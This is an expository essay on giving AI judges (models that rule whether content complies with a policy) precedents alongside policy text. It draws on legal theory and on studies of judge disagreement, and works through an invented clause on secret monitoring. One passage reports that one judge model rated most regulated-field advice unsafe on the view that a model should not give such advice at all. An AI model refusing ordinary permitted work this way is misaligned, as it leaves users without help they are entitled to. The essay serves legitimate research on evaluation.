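# Precedents alongside policy text for AI judges

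## Why policy text leaves some cases undecided

An AI judge is a language model, or a system built on one, that decides whether a piece of content or another model's reply complies with a written policy. The policy text is a set of clauses in ordinary prose, and the judge's decision on a case is its verdict. Some developers also give the judge precedents, which are past or worked cases shown with their rulings and sometimes the reasons. Courts similarly read a statute alongside earlier decisions under it, for much the same reason. Rules written in general terms leave some cases undecided, and a decided case may help settle them.

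He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, used a common kind of judge prompt. It describes the model as an expert in rule compliance and supplies one rule, a user's request and an AI's reply. The model must say whether the reply complies, yes or no, and give a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation. By contrast, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models for separate yes/no answers on whether a reply refuses, is safe, is helpful, explains itself, includes warnings and takes account of the cultural cues in the request, with a one-line explanation for each answer.

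A company can use such a judge to filter live traffic or to score a new model before release. Companies also use judges in training. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model compares two replies against a written principle, and its preferences become the training signal for another model. If the judge reads a clause oddly, that reading carries over into the trained model's behaviour.

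### An invented clause about monitoring

The following example is invented, and it will serve throughout.

- **Clause:** "The assistant must not help a user secretly monitor another adult."
- **Precedent A:** a user asks how to hide a tracker on a spouse's car, and the assistant explains. Ruling: violating.
- **Precedent B:** a user asks how to turn on location sharing on a ten-year-old's phone, and the assistant explains. Ruling: compliant.
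- **New case:** a daughter asks how to fit a GPS watch on her father, who has dementia and cannot follow an explanation of what the watch does. The assistant explains.

The father is an adult, and he will not know that the watch reports where he is, which is most of what "secretly monitor another adult" means. But the watch sits in plain sight on his wrist, and his daughter would tell him about it if she could. The reply violates the policy if "secretly" means "without the person's knowledge" but complies if it means "by concealment." Both readings are reasonable, so careful readers of the policy can disagree about this borderline case. The precedents also support different rulings. Like the spouse in A, the father is an adult who has not agreed to be monitored, but like the child in B, he depends on the person who wants to know where he is.

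### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the name "open texture" for the way general rules leave some cases undecided. He discusses it mainly in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A motor-car is clearly a vehicle. Bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates share some of the car's features but lack others, and no settled convention about the word "vehicle" decides whether they count.

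Hart thought better drafting could not settle every case in advance, because people who make rules do not know all the combinations of facts that will come up, and so have not fully decided what they want. Whoever banned vehicles from the park chose quiet over the convenience of motorists, but never considered whether to choose it over a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When a toy car turns up, somebody has to weigh those two interests for the first time, and their decision makes the rule's aim more definite.

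The monitoring clause has the same gap. Its (imaginary) drafters had presumably decided that a spouse's privacy outweighs a suspicious partner's wish to know, but they had not decided whether a confused man's privacy outweighs his chance of being found on a cold night. Since the clause doesn't contain that decision, even a more intelligent judge would not find it by thinking harder about the word "secretly".

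Drafters can force an answer in an unclear case by choosing some features of a plain case and declaring them sufficient, whatever else is true of the new case. Hart called this vice formalism and objected that it settles issues "in advance, but also in the dark". He thought that canons of interpretation (rules for reading rules, such as "give words their ordinary meaning") could reduce doubt but not eliminate it, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting.

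On Hart's account, a person applying a rule to a borderline case can still compare it with the plain case that the rule's wording marks out, and ask whether the two are alike enough in the respects that matter. The wording then works roughly as an example does. Hart did not think examples were clearer than rules. In one of his, a father takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to do the same. The boy has to work out which parts of what his father did count, such as which hand he used or whether he put the hat under the seat, and only his general sense of what adults care about in churches will help him. A judge with Precedent A in its prompt has the same problem with the tracker, the car and the marriage.

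An early objection to Hart concerned the plain cases, which he thought the words of a rule settled. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts the 1958 exchange in which Lon Fuller asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller held that one cannot tell whether the ban covers this one without asking what the ban is for. The monitoring clause raises the same problem when a man asks how to check his wife's location without her noticing, so that he can time the guests' arrival at her surprise party. The words clearly cover his request, but it is hard to believe the drafters meant them to. If Fuller is right, a judge that follows only the words can go wrong even when their meaning is clear.

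Schauer reads Hart's park example as a reply to the legal realists, who Hart thought had overestimated how uncertain law is in everyday life because they focused on hard appellate cases. Disputes that reach a court are a skewed sample, since people seldom litigate what is obvious. An AI judge on live traffic sees the obvious cases too, so most of its cases should be clear.

Writers on AI alignment have recently taken up Hart's account. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) treats legal theory and AI alignment as sharing a problem, the difficulty of specifying in advance, in natural language, what a decision-maker should do in a truly new situation. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) emphasizes the role of precedents in Hart's account, in which decisions about a disputed phrase accumulate until readers can work out its meaning from them.

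### Measuring how far readers disagree

He and colleagues found a way to put a number on open texture, or at least on something close to it. They collect yes/no verdicts on one conversation under one rule from a panel of "reasonable interpreters". If a share *p* of the panel answers yes, the disagreement is the Shannon entropy of the split:

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A unanimous panel scores 0 and an even split scores 1. With five judges, a four-to-one vote gives 0.72 and a three-to-two vote gives 0.97. The average over many conversations measures how contested the rule is in practice.

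Their panel consisted of five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and took the conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. On 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The panel failed to reach consensus on 94% of conversations under a rule that a reply must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, but on only 21% under a rule about respecting freedom of thought, expression and religion.

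Even 21% is a lot if Hart was right that most cases are plain, but some of this disagreement probably has little to do with borderline cases. Anthropic wrote its principles for choosing the better of two replies, but He and colleagues recast them as demands on a single reply, and some work less well in that form. For example, a reply about a spreadsheet formula does not clearly recognise a right to equality. Whether it therefore breaks the rule depends on whether the rule applies to spreadsheets at all, and five sensible judges could split on that every time, even when none of the cases is hard.

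### Telling the judge how to read

One of the two remedies He and colleagues tried keeps the rule unchanged and adds an instruction on how to interpret it. They wrote twelve such instructions, drawing on the canons in *Reading Law*, a treatise by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Under "Narrow", the judge applies the plain words without guessing at their purpose. Under "Broad", the judge serves the rule's purpose, even if that means departing somewhat from the wording. Others are more specific. Under "Negative Implication", for instance, the judge treats a list as complete, so anything it omits is outside the rule. They tested all twelve on the five most contested rules, with 5,000 conversations for each.

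| Rule, in brief | Entropy with no instruction | Lowest entropy with an instruction | Highest entropy with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Show flexibility, prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

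Most instructions reduced disagreement, but none did so for every rule. Negative Implication gave the best result on the equality and human-control rules but did nothing for the caution rule. A stricter count subtracts the disagreement an instruction creates in conversations where the panel had agreed. On that count, eleven of the twelve instructions created more disagreement than they removed for the rule about humanity's benefit. The lowest scores also slightly overstate the method's benefit, because choosing the best of twelve instructions after seeing the results partly selects for luck. Even the best result is far from full agreement. An average of 0.40 is what the panel would score if it split four to one on 55% of conversations and agreed on the rest. These results fit Hart's remark that canons diminish doubt without eliminating it.

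Where the Narrow and Broad instructions led to opposite verdicts, the judge's verdict with no instruction usually matched the Broad one, so a rule given alone is not neutral. The strength of this leaning varied by model, and on a few rules most models leaned toward the Narrow verdict. A judge that receives only the daughter's case and the monitoring clause will therefore settle on some reading of "secretly", and the developer may never learn which.

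### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy changes the text. He and colleagues made a panel of twelve by prompting one judge model with each of the twelve instructions in turn, and chose the five rules that split this panel most. The entropies are therefore not comparable with those in the table. A smaller model then proposed revisions. In one version, it was given a few conversations on which the panel had split badly, wrote ten candidate rules per round, and kept the one with the lowest entropy, for up to ten rounds. In the other, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding agreement among the interpreters and penalizing departures from the original wording.

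On the 5,000 test conversations, the chosen revisions nearly eliminated disagreement, reducing entropy from between 0.27 and 0.41 for the five original rules to between 0.02 and 0.10. Entropy for the most contested original rule, "minimize overall threats to humanity", fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when it was reworded as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity".

Revising a rule can increase agreement between judges just by changing the rule's meaning, so He and colleagues asked seven people whether each revision had done so substantially. They mostly said no for the trained model's revisions and yes for those from the round-by-round method. One round-by-round revision turned a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

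A majority of the seven accepted a subtler change, which replaced the rule that a reply "must discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty with a rule that it "must not promote or condone" them. A reply that never touches on torture arguably breaks the original rule but certainly satisfies the revision. Since most conversations never touch on torture, the edit settles a great many verdicts. The revised rule may well be better, but it is a different rule, and the entropy score does not distinguish clarifying a rule from changing it.

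The same could happen to the monitoring clause. Suppose the drafters replace it with "The assistant must not help a user track the location of an adult who has not consented." The father has not consented, so every judge will rule that the reply violates the clause, and the daughter will go without help because of a decision that nobody made with her in mind. He et al. acknowledge that their rewriting improves consistency but does not guarantee that the result matches the rulemaker's intent. They also list following earlier rulings as one way legal systems limit ambiguity, but they did not test it.

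### Scoring a judge

Whether precedents do better is an empirical question, and the relevant studies report their results in a few standard measures. Most of these measures compare the judge's verdicts with reference rulings, usually from human reviewers. For example, 10 of 100 cases might violate the policy according to the reference rulings, while the judge flags 8 cases, 6 of which are among those 10.

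| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases where the verdict matches the reference | (6 + 88) / 100 = 94% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that do violate | 6 / 8 = 75% |
| Recall | Share of violating cases that the judge flags | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R) | 0.67 |
| Flagging rate | Share of all cases that the judge rules violating | 8 / 100 = 8% |

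The high accuracy here means little because a judge that never flagged anything would score 90% on the same cases with a recall of zero. Studies of rare violations therefore rely on F1, which does not count the 88 compliant cases that the judge being tested correctly left unflagged.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires a score for each case, not just a verdict. The score can come from the judge's stated confidence, so that "does not comply, 90" becomes a violation score of 90 and "complies, 90" becomes 10. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen violating case scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a judge with an excellent AUROC can still flag far too many cases if its threshold is too low.

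Agreement between two judges needs no reference rulings, but it does need a correction for luck. Suppose two judges each flag 10 of 100 cases, and 5 of the flags fall on the same cases. Then there are 5 cases that both flag, 5 that only one of them flags, 5 that only the other flags, and 85 that neither does. They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 cases, so raw agreement is 90%. But two judges who flagged a tenth of the cases at random would both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them and both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and so would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieved:

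κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea and can handle more than two judges.

Correcting for chance can greatly change how much judges appear to agree. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had their six judges rate the safety of replies to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and to requests for automated decisions about people. On the English replies, raw agreement was 74% but alpha was −0.04, no better than chance. On replies to requests about violence, crime and similar overt harms, raw agreement was 92% and alpha was 0.60. Agreement on the first group was low partly because one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all. The judges disagreed about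 what "safe" covers, which the prompt had left them to work out for themselves.

The same study points out that chance correction has its own weakness. When nearly all cases get the same label, a couple of stray verdicts can lower alpha sharply even though the judges almost always agree. For example, the six judges had a raw agreement of 99.8% on whether the English advice replies were refusals, but an alpha of only 0.40, so it is useful to have both figures.

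### Agreeing and being right

None of the agreement measures shows that a verdict is correct. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same question in two wordings and scored each judge by how often its verdict stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement somewhat on all four tasks, even after accounting for the judges' tendency to contradict themselves on an identical prompt. But a judge that gives the same wrong verdict under both wordings on every item gets a perfect 1.0, because the score is intended to measure stability separately from correctness.

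When two judges return opposite yes/no verdicts on a case, exactly one of them is right, so a pair that disagrees on 10% of cases cannot average better than 95% accuracy. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however. Suppose the people responsible for the monitoring policy consider the GPS watch and rule it compliant. Two judges that both flag it, perhaps because both matched it to the tracker in Precedent A, agree but are both wrong. A set of precedents could similarly raise the kappa between judges across a whole workload while moving all of them away from what the policy's owners want.

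Correctness is also harder to define on borderline cases, where precedents ought to be most useful. Any careful reader can supply the reference ruling for a plain case, but careful readers disagree about borderline ones, and if Hart is right, the policy text does not determine an answer. Someone with authority over the policy has to choose one. Until then, a judge's "accuracy" on the daughter's request measures its agreement with whichever annotator labeled the case.

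## How precedent supplements statutes in law, and how far the comparison holds

When a court case depends on an unclear phrase in a statute, the judge has the authority to choose a reading, and must choose one to decide who wins. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, that choice also constrains judges in later cases, a practice called *stare decisis*, or standing by things decided.

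### Which decisions bind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* separates two kinds of authority that a past decision can have. A decision has theoretical authority if the way the court made it, such as with able judges and good evidence, gives other people reason to think it correct. A doctor's second opinion has this kind of authority, and a patient who comes to doubt it can disregard it. Common-law precedents have practical authority, which means that they partly determine what the law is, so later courts must follow them even when they think the earlier court got the law wrong.

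A court's rank determines which other courts' decisions it must follow. Federal trial judges in the United States must follow the appeals court for their circuit, and the English Court of Appeal must follow the country's highest court. Most appeal courts must also follow their own earlier decisions, though the exceptions vary widely. Decisions from lower courts or other countries do not bind a judge but may still be persuasive, meaning that the judge can weigh them and is free to reject them. Precedents for AI judges divide the same way, into binding precedents, which determine the verdict once the judge finds that they apply, and advisory precedents, which the judge is free to depart from.

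Only part of a court's decision is binding. In a common-law judgment, the judge typically recites the facts, identifies the disputed question of law, reasons about it, rules on it and announces the winner. The binding part, called the *ratio decidendi* or ratio, is the ruling on the disputed question, tied to the facts that the court treated as crucial. Other remarks are *obiter dicta*, things said in passing, and are not binding. If a judge rules on a tracker hidden in a spouse's car and adds that she would probably take the same view of a shared phone account, her comment about the phone account is obiter.

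Finding the ratio can be hard, since judges rarely write it out, and when they do, their exact wording does not bind later courts. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. That decision could be read as covering drinks, things people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A later court looks to the first court's reasoning to decide which reading is right. Precedent A, the tracker on the spouse's car, has a ruling but no reasoning, so an AI judge cannot tell from it whether the ruling concerned spouses, cars or covert monitoring in general.

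### Distinguishing and overruling

A later court can decline to follow a precedent whose ratio covers the new facts if it finds a relevant difference between the two cases. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away property and a court orders the recipient, who paid nothing, to give it back. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but has since used the property as security for a loan. The second court may distinguish the first case on that ground and let this recipient keep the property.

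A court that distinguishes an earlier case must keep the conditions in the earlier ruling and add to them, and its own ruling must still produce the earlier result on the earlier facts. The court also cannot rely on something that was already true in the earlier case. If the recipient in that case acted in good faith but still had to return the property, a later court cannot use good faith to distinguish its case, because that would imply that the earlier court weighed the considerations wrongly.

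Overruling a precedent deprives it of its force, and only some courts can do it. An appeal court must at least think its own decision wrong to overrule it, and usually has to meet a higher standard, such as "plainly" wrong. Every court can distinguish a precedent, so a trial judge who could never overrule the highest court can still find that its precedent does not govern the case at hand. In an AI system, the judge might distinguish a precedent while deciding a case, but the people who maintain the case library would naturally do the overruling.

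### Settling a vague term in a statute

In 2022, a federal judge in Florida had to decide whether "sanitation" in a public-health statute covered a requirement to wear masks on public transport. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes how she found two dictionary senses, cleaning something and keeping something clean. Only the second would cover masks. She judged the first more common in a large collection of English text and struck the requirement down. Other researchers analysed the same word with similar methods and reached the opposite conclusion.

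The statute's wording allowed both readings, and a trial judge's choice between them does not bind other courts. If the country's highest court had chosen, every judge below it would have had to read "sanitation" that way, even though the statute's text had not changed. Over the years, courts can issue dozens of such rulings on a short statutory phrase, so a lawyer who knows only the text will often not know what the statute requires.

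This happens in codified systems too, where judges officially apply the law and do not make it. The French law of civil wrongs, roughly equivalent to negligence and other torts, rests on five fairly short articles of the Civil Code. Lawyers regularly cite a vast body of cases interpreting those articles in French courts, although the courts' judgments have traditionally cited only the articles. Caputo mentions a civil-law doctrine, *jurisprudence constante*, under which a long series of similar decisions gains something like the force of precedent. An AI judge that reads ten past rulings on similar requests and may depart from any one of them is arguably closer to this doctrine than to English practice, although Caputo limits his comparison to common-law countries.

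### Reasons to follow a ruling that may be wrong

Courts would hardly need a doctrine of precedent if they only had to follow correct decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore discusses what could justify following a decision that may be mistaken, and treats some of the usual answers as stronger than others.

One reason for courts to follow precedent is equality, the idea that they should treat like cases alike. This is a good argument when the law left two outcomes equally open and the first court had to choose one, but a poor argument for repeating an error, since the first litigant's bad luck is no reason to inflict the same on the second. Another argument appeals to people's expectations, but it is circular, because people are entitled to expect courts to follow past decisions only if the courts already have a good reason to do so. The encyclopedia puts more weight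 on replicability. Judges make mistakes and disagree with each other, but if they follow past decisions, other people can predict what they will do. That can justify following even some erroneous decisions, though the value of predictability has to be weighed against the harm the error does.

The argument from equality suits AI judges well in borderline cases. If Hart was right that the policy text leaves such cases open, once the policy's owners have ruled the GPS watch compliant for one daughter, the next daughter in the same position has a fair claim to the same help. The only reason to follow a mistaken ruling in a plain case is predictability. Such a ruling can also do more damage than a court's error, because an AI judge may apply it thousands of times a day.

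### A rule, a result or a ranking of reasons

Suppose that the owners of the monitoring policy add a third precedent, again invented.

- **Precedent C:** a man worries about his adult sister, who walks home alone from late shifts. She has refused to share her location with him. He asks how to hide a tracker in her bag, and the assistant explains. Ruling: violating, because he would be monitoring her without her knowledge.

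Three features of this request are what legal theorists call factors, meaning facts that favour one side. The secrecy and the sister's refusal favour a ruling of violating, and the man's worry about her safety favours a ruling of compliant. There are at least three accounts of what the ruling commits a later judge to.

On one account, the ruling lays down a rule, much as a legislature would, and the rule governs every case that meets its conditions. Here the rule might be that helping a user track an adult without that adult's knowledge violates the policy. This account has trouble explaining distinguishing, because it is odd to call something a rule if the most junior court can add an exception whenever it finds a relevant difference. Defenders have proposed limits on the practice. Joseph Raz suggested that a later court may make only the changes the first court would have made, and Frederick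 Schauer proposed a presumption against distinguishing, but according to the encyclopedia, courts observe neither restriction.

The result account disregards the stated reason. A precedent binds only later cases that are at least as strong for the side that won. The new case must contain every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent, and no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes this as *a fortiori* reasoning, from the Latin for "with stronger reason".

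Grant Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) gives the third account, in which a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) developed this idea into a formal model, the reason model. It represents each precedent as a set of factors, an outcome, and a reason, which is the set of factors favoring the winning side that the court considered sufficient for the outcome. In ruling, the court ranked that reason above all the losing side's factors combined.

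### The reason model at work

In Precedent C the reason is secrecy alone, and the only factor on the losing side is worry. The ruling therefore establishes one ranking:

{worry} < {secrecy}

A precedent with reason R ranks every set of winning-side factors that includes R above any set of the losing side's factors from that case. A collection of precedents is inconsistent if it ranks one set both above and below another. A later judge may reach any decision that does not make a consistent collection inconsistent.

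Now a woman asks how to track her adult brother without telling him, because he hikes alone. Nobody has asked him to share his location, so the factors are secrecy, which favors ruling the reply violating, and worry, which favors ruling it compliant. To rule the reply compliant, the judge would have to hold that worry outweighs secrecy ({secrecy} < {worry}). This contradicts Precedent C, so the judge must rule the reply violating.

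Next consider the daughter and the GPS watch, and suppose that she is also her father's legal guardian. If the judge accepts that the watch is secret, the factors are secrecy on one side, and worry, incapacity and guardianship on the other. A judge who rules the reply compliant because of the incapacity and the guardianship establishes this ranking:

{secrecy} < {incapacity, guardianship}

That doesn't conflict with Precedent C, which ranked secrecy above worry, because no one had yet compared secrecy with guardianship. The judge has distinguished Precedent C, and the new ranking will bind the next judge who hears from a guardian in the same position. The model only excludes decisions that contradict earlier ones, so the judge could equally have ruled the reply violating, and Precedent C doesn't settle which ruling is better.

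The three accounts give different answers across a range of requests:

| New request | Strict rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister has refused, and the user has also stalked her | Violating | Violating | Violating |
| Brother hikes alone, and nobody has asked him | Violating | Open | Violating |
| Father has dementia, and the user is his guardian | Violating | Open | Open |

The result account and the reason account give different answers in the brother's case. It lacks the refusal present in Precedent C, so it is a slightly weaker case for violating, and on the result account the judge is free. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers*, a 2022 paper on these formal models, treats the result model as the special case of the reason model in which the reason includes every factor on the winning side. If a precedent has no reason attached, as with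 Precedent A, a careful judge can therefore infer only the narrower constraint, so recording the reason makes each precedent cover more cases.

The strict rule looks harsh in the father's case, but few lawyers hold such a strict view. If courts may narrow a rule within the limits described above, this approach becomes equivalent to the reason model. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, a later paper by Horty, proves this and argues that courts are better understood as building a shared ranking of reasons, case by case, than as writing and amending rules. Horty's book on the subject (2025) adds that people also reason this way outside courts, including when they apply open-textured words.

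### Where the models run out

The use of factors comes from research on AI and law. Kevin Ashley built HYPO, an early computer model of legal argument, in the 1980s. HYPO treats cases as sets of factors, as the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) notes, and it used them to construct arguments about trade-secret disputes. Somebody has to supply these systems with the factors. For the GPS watch, that is half the dispute, because whether the watch is secret depends on how the judge reads "secretly". A judge can use the reason model to rank secrecy against worry, but must first decide whether secrecy is present.

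Precedents also constrain courts less when there are many factors. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) works with 26, which allow 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible descriptions of a case. With so many combinations, a court can nearly always avoid following a precedent by pointing to a factor that the earlier case lacked. The reason model reduces this problem but does not remove it, since the additional factor need not be important. If left-handedness were listed as a factor for compliance, a judge could decline to follow Precedent C because the hiking brother is left-handed. The paper proposes applying precedents to one issue at a time, such as whether the owner took measures to keep the information secret. Each issue involves only a few factors, and the paper estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would then settle every combination, even on the result model. A policy clause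 could similarly be divided into issues, with separate precedents on what counts as secret and on who may consent for someone else.

Precedents can also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which a court decides for the defendant, although the plaintiff had won an earlier case with more in the defendant's favour and less in the plaintiff's. The basic result and reason models do not cover such conflicts. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) attaches a court and a date to each case to work out which precedents bind. It also notes that a court cannot be expected to follow a decision from the same day or week, since it may not yet have been able to read the reasons. An AI judge that decides thousands of cases in parallel constantly has this problem.

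### Caputo's comparison

Caputo argues that the similarity between law and AI alignment is structural. In his simplified picture of a court, a judge starts with the statute, looks to precedents, extracts a pattern from them and extends it to the new facts. Each application makes the law's meaning a little more specific. When the precedents support several extensions equally well, the judge chooses among them by considering justice, policy or principle. He says a language model similarly finds patterns in its training data and extends them to a new prompt. Alignment applies when matching past patterns isn't enough and developers want the output to reflect particular values.

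Caputo pairs two methods of alignment with two theories of law. He matches Constitutional AI, which uses general written principles, with Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should read the law in light of the principles that best justify it. He matches alignment through cases with Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning as analogy. On Sunstein's account, judges can agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on the theory behind it. This is attractive for AI because the people whose values a model is meant to respect don't share a moral theory either. One of the case-based methods Caputo has in mind is Chen and Zhang's case law grounding, which gives past decisions to people or models as they decide new cases.

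The comparison is weakest when it treats training data as precedent. Text in a training set influences a model, but nobody with authority issued it as a ruling, and it has no ratio decidendi. A model cannot cite the particular documents that led to its verdict, so nobody can argue that those documents are distinguishable. Training data has at most theoretical authority, and usually less. The comparison is much stronger for precedents that a developer gives the judge. Precedent C has an author, a ruling and a reason, and the policy's owners can withdraw it.

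### The objection to reasoning by analogy

If the argument for using precedents rests on analogy, it is open to an old dispute about whether analogy is reasoning at all. Any two cases have something in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a knife, which is like a gun if the issue is weapons and like a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery. So anyone who calls two cases alike must already have a view about which similarities matter, and that view comes from the justification for the earlier decision. Critics, most persistently Larry Alexander, conclude that the analogy itself adds nothing to the reasoning. If the justification is sound, a judge can apply it directly. If the earlier decision was wrong, any principle that fits it will be wrong too, and it is hard to see why a judge should apply that principle to a new person.

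The usual defence of analogies is mainly that they make decisions more predictable among judges who work from the same incomplete materials and do not fully share each other's values. This still requires a fair amount of agreement, because a judge who has no idea why a court reached a decision cannot tell what is analogous to it. Legal education and the selection of judges help to maintain this agreement. Copies of a single model share it almost automatically, but different models may not. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, for example, a precedent about careful financial advice would presumably have meant something different to the one judge that objected to all such advice than to the other five.

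I think the critics are right about what makes an analogy good. An AI judge that picks precedents by similar wording does not account for which similarities matter. Some legal scholars have proposed measuring how far the numerical representation of "stroller" lies from that of "vehicle" to help decide what a park's ban covers. Pruss and Allen cite legal scholar Kevin Tobia's reply that context, not similarity scores, determines what words mean in law. Any such distance measure would class Fuller's truck on its pedestal as a vehicle. But the critics' argument does not show that precedents are useless to an AI judge. If the reason for a ruling is what carries over to the next case, a precedent that includes its reason gives the judge something to apply, and the facts of the case help show how broadly the drafters meant that reason.

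### A public constitution and an AI court

A company that writes its own precedents still makes the choices by itself. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, thinks this undermines the authority of AI systems and identifies two deficits. The first is opacity, since people subject to an AI's decisions often can't find out how it reached them. The second is that an AI system doesn't belong to a political community, whereas a court's decisions draw legitimacy from the society whose norms it shares and whose members can argue with it. Anthropic's written constitution partly addresses the first deficit because the public can read and criticise its principles, but it does little to explain individual decisions. It doesn't address the second deficit because a private company drafted it.

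Abiri proposes that the public draft a constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultation, and that every frontier model operating in the jurisdiction be trained on it. The plan also includes AI courts and a compliance system. The clause on secret monitoring, for example, does not settle the father's case, but a court with public authority would. Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment, and it assumes that Constitutional AI can do what its developers claim. That assumption matters even more for rulings than for principles, because a ruling in the father's case would accomplish little if models went on interpreting "secretly" as they had before.

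Pruss and Allen give an argument for having some such body. They discuss American judges who want to ask language models what ordinary people take a legal word to mean. They argue that even an accurate report would not settle what the law should require, because applying a legal term to a new situation involves a choice about values, and a summary of common usage has no democratic mandate to make that choice. An AI judge that receives only the policy text makes its choices in roughly this way, whereas precedents at least allow an identifiable person to make them.

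### What a court has and an AI judge does not

A hierarchy is the easiest part of a court system to copy. A developer can record who made each ruling and when, and let a policy lead's decision prevail over a contract reviewer's. Enforcement is harder to copy. A trial judge who ignores a binding precedent can expect a higher court to reverse the decision. For a model, a precedent is only an instruction, and someone has to build a check to detect when the model doesn't follow it.

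Published reasons are also possible, up to a point. Human reviewers can write reasons for their rulings as judges do. An AI judge can too, but a model can write a fluent paragraph in favour of either verdict on the GPS watch, and a reader can't tell from the paragraph what led to the verdict. Abiri's worry about the opacity of individual decisions applies here. Still, human judges may also find their reasons after reaching their conclusions, and a court's written reason constrains later courts however the judge actually reached the decision. A model's written reason could have the same effect if people approved it and the system held later verdicts to it.

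Appeals work in some settings, such as when a platform removes a user's post and the user can ask a person to review it. But when an AI judge scores replies to train another model, nobody receives the verdict, so nobody can object. Harmful replies that a judge wrongly approves also go unchallenged, because a woman whose husband learned from a chatbot how to track her car has no way of knowing that a judge passed the reply. Developers can usefully have people review a random sample of verdicts, but this finds the worst mistakes less reliably than people with a grievance do.

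The parties are the hardest part of a court to replace. Distinguishing a precedent usually begins with a lawyer whose client will lose if it applies, and who therefore has every reason to look for a relevant difference between the cases. A developer can imitate this by having one model argue that Precedent C governs the father's case and another argue that it doesn't, but this would not produce evidence. A court could ask the daughter for the guardianship order and a doctor's report on her father. The AI judge has only the conversation, and once a ruling favors guardians, anyone who wants to track another adult can claim to be the legal guardian.

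## What a precedent contains and where the rulings come from

A published judgment gives later lawyers the facts, the disputed question and the court's reasoning as well as the result. A precedent for an AI judge contains only what somebody chose to record, often a line of text and a label, and the judge has to guess the rest.

### The fields of a record

A full record has five fields:

- **Case text:** the post, request or reply under review, with enough context to understand it.
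- **Ruling:** violating or compliant, or a finer label such as a level of risk.
- **Clause:** the part of the policy text that the ruling applies.
- **Reason:** why the clause leads to that ruling on these facts.
- **Facts that would have changed the ruling:** the differences that would have led the same author to the opposite answer.

Existing systems include only some of these fields. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation system at Meta whose library entries hold a prompt, a label, an explanation and an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text, used to find similar texts). *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. Its entries hold the original post, a structured digest of it, an embedding, a label, a rationale and a similarity threshold. Neither design has a field for the clause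 or for the facts that would have changed the ruling.

The case text in a precedent can be the full post, a summary or a digest. Lu and colleagues argue that a full post contains a lot of noise, while a summary can drop the words that make the post a violation. Their digest keeps about six to eight suspicious passages word for word and adds a short statement of the post's main claim, topic and type of expression. They compared the three formats on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts about hostility between men and women. Recall on the unsafe posts was 64.6% with the raw text, 72.5% with a summary and 85.2% with the digest. They had trained a model on 100,000 annotated posts to write the digests, so some of the gain may come from that training rather than the format. The monitoring example shows how a summary can lose an important detail, since "daughter asks about GPS watch for elderly father"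 leaves out the dementia.

Naming the clause matters most when the ruling is "compliant", because a reply can comply with the clause on secret monitoring and still break another, such as the one on medical advice. Without the clause, the ruling would imply that the reply complies with the whole policy.

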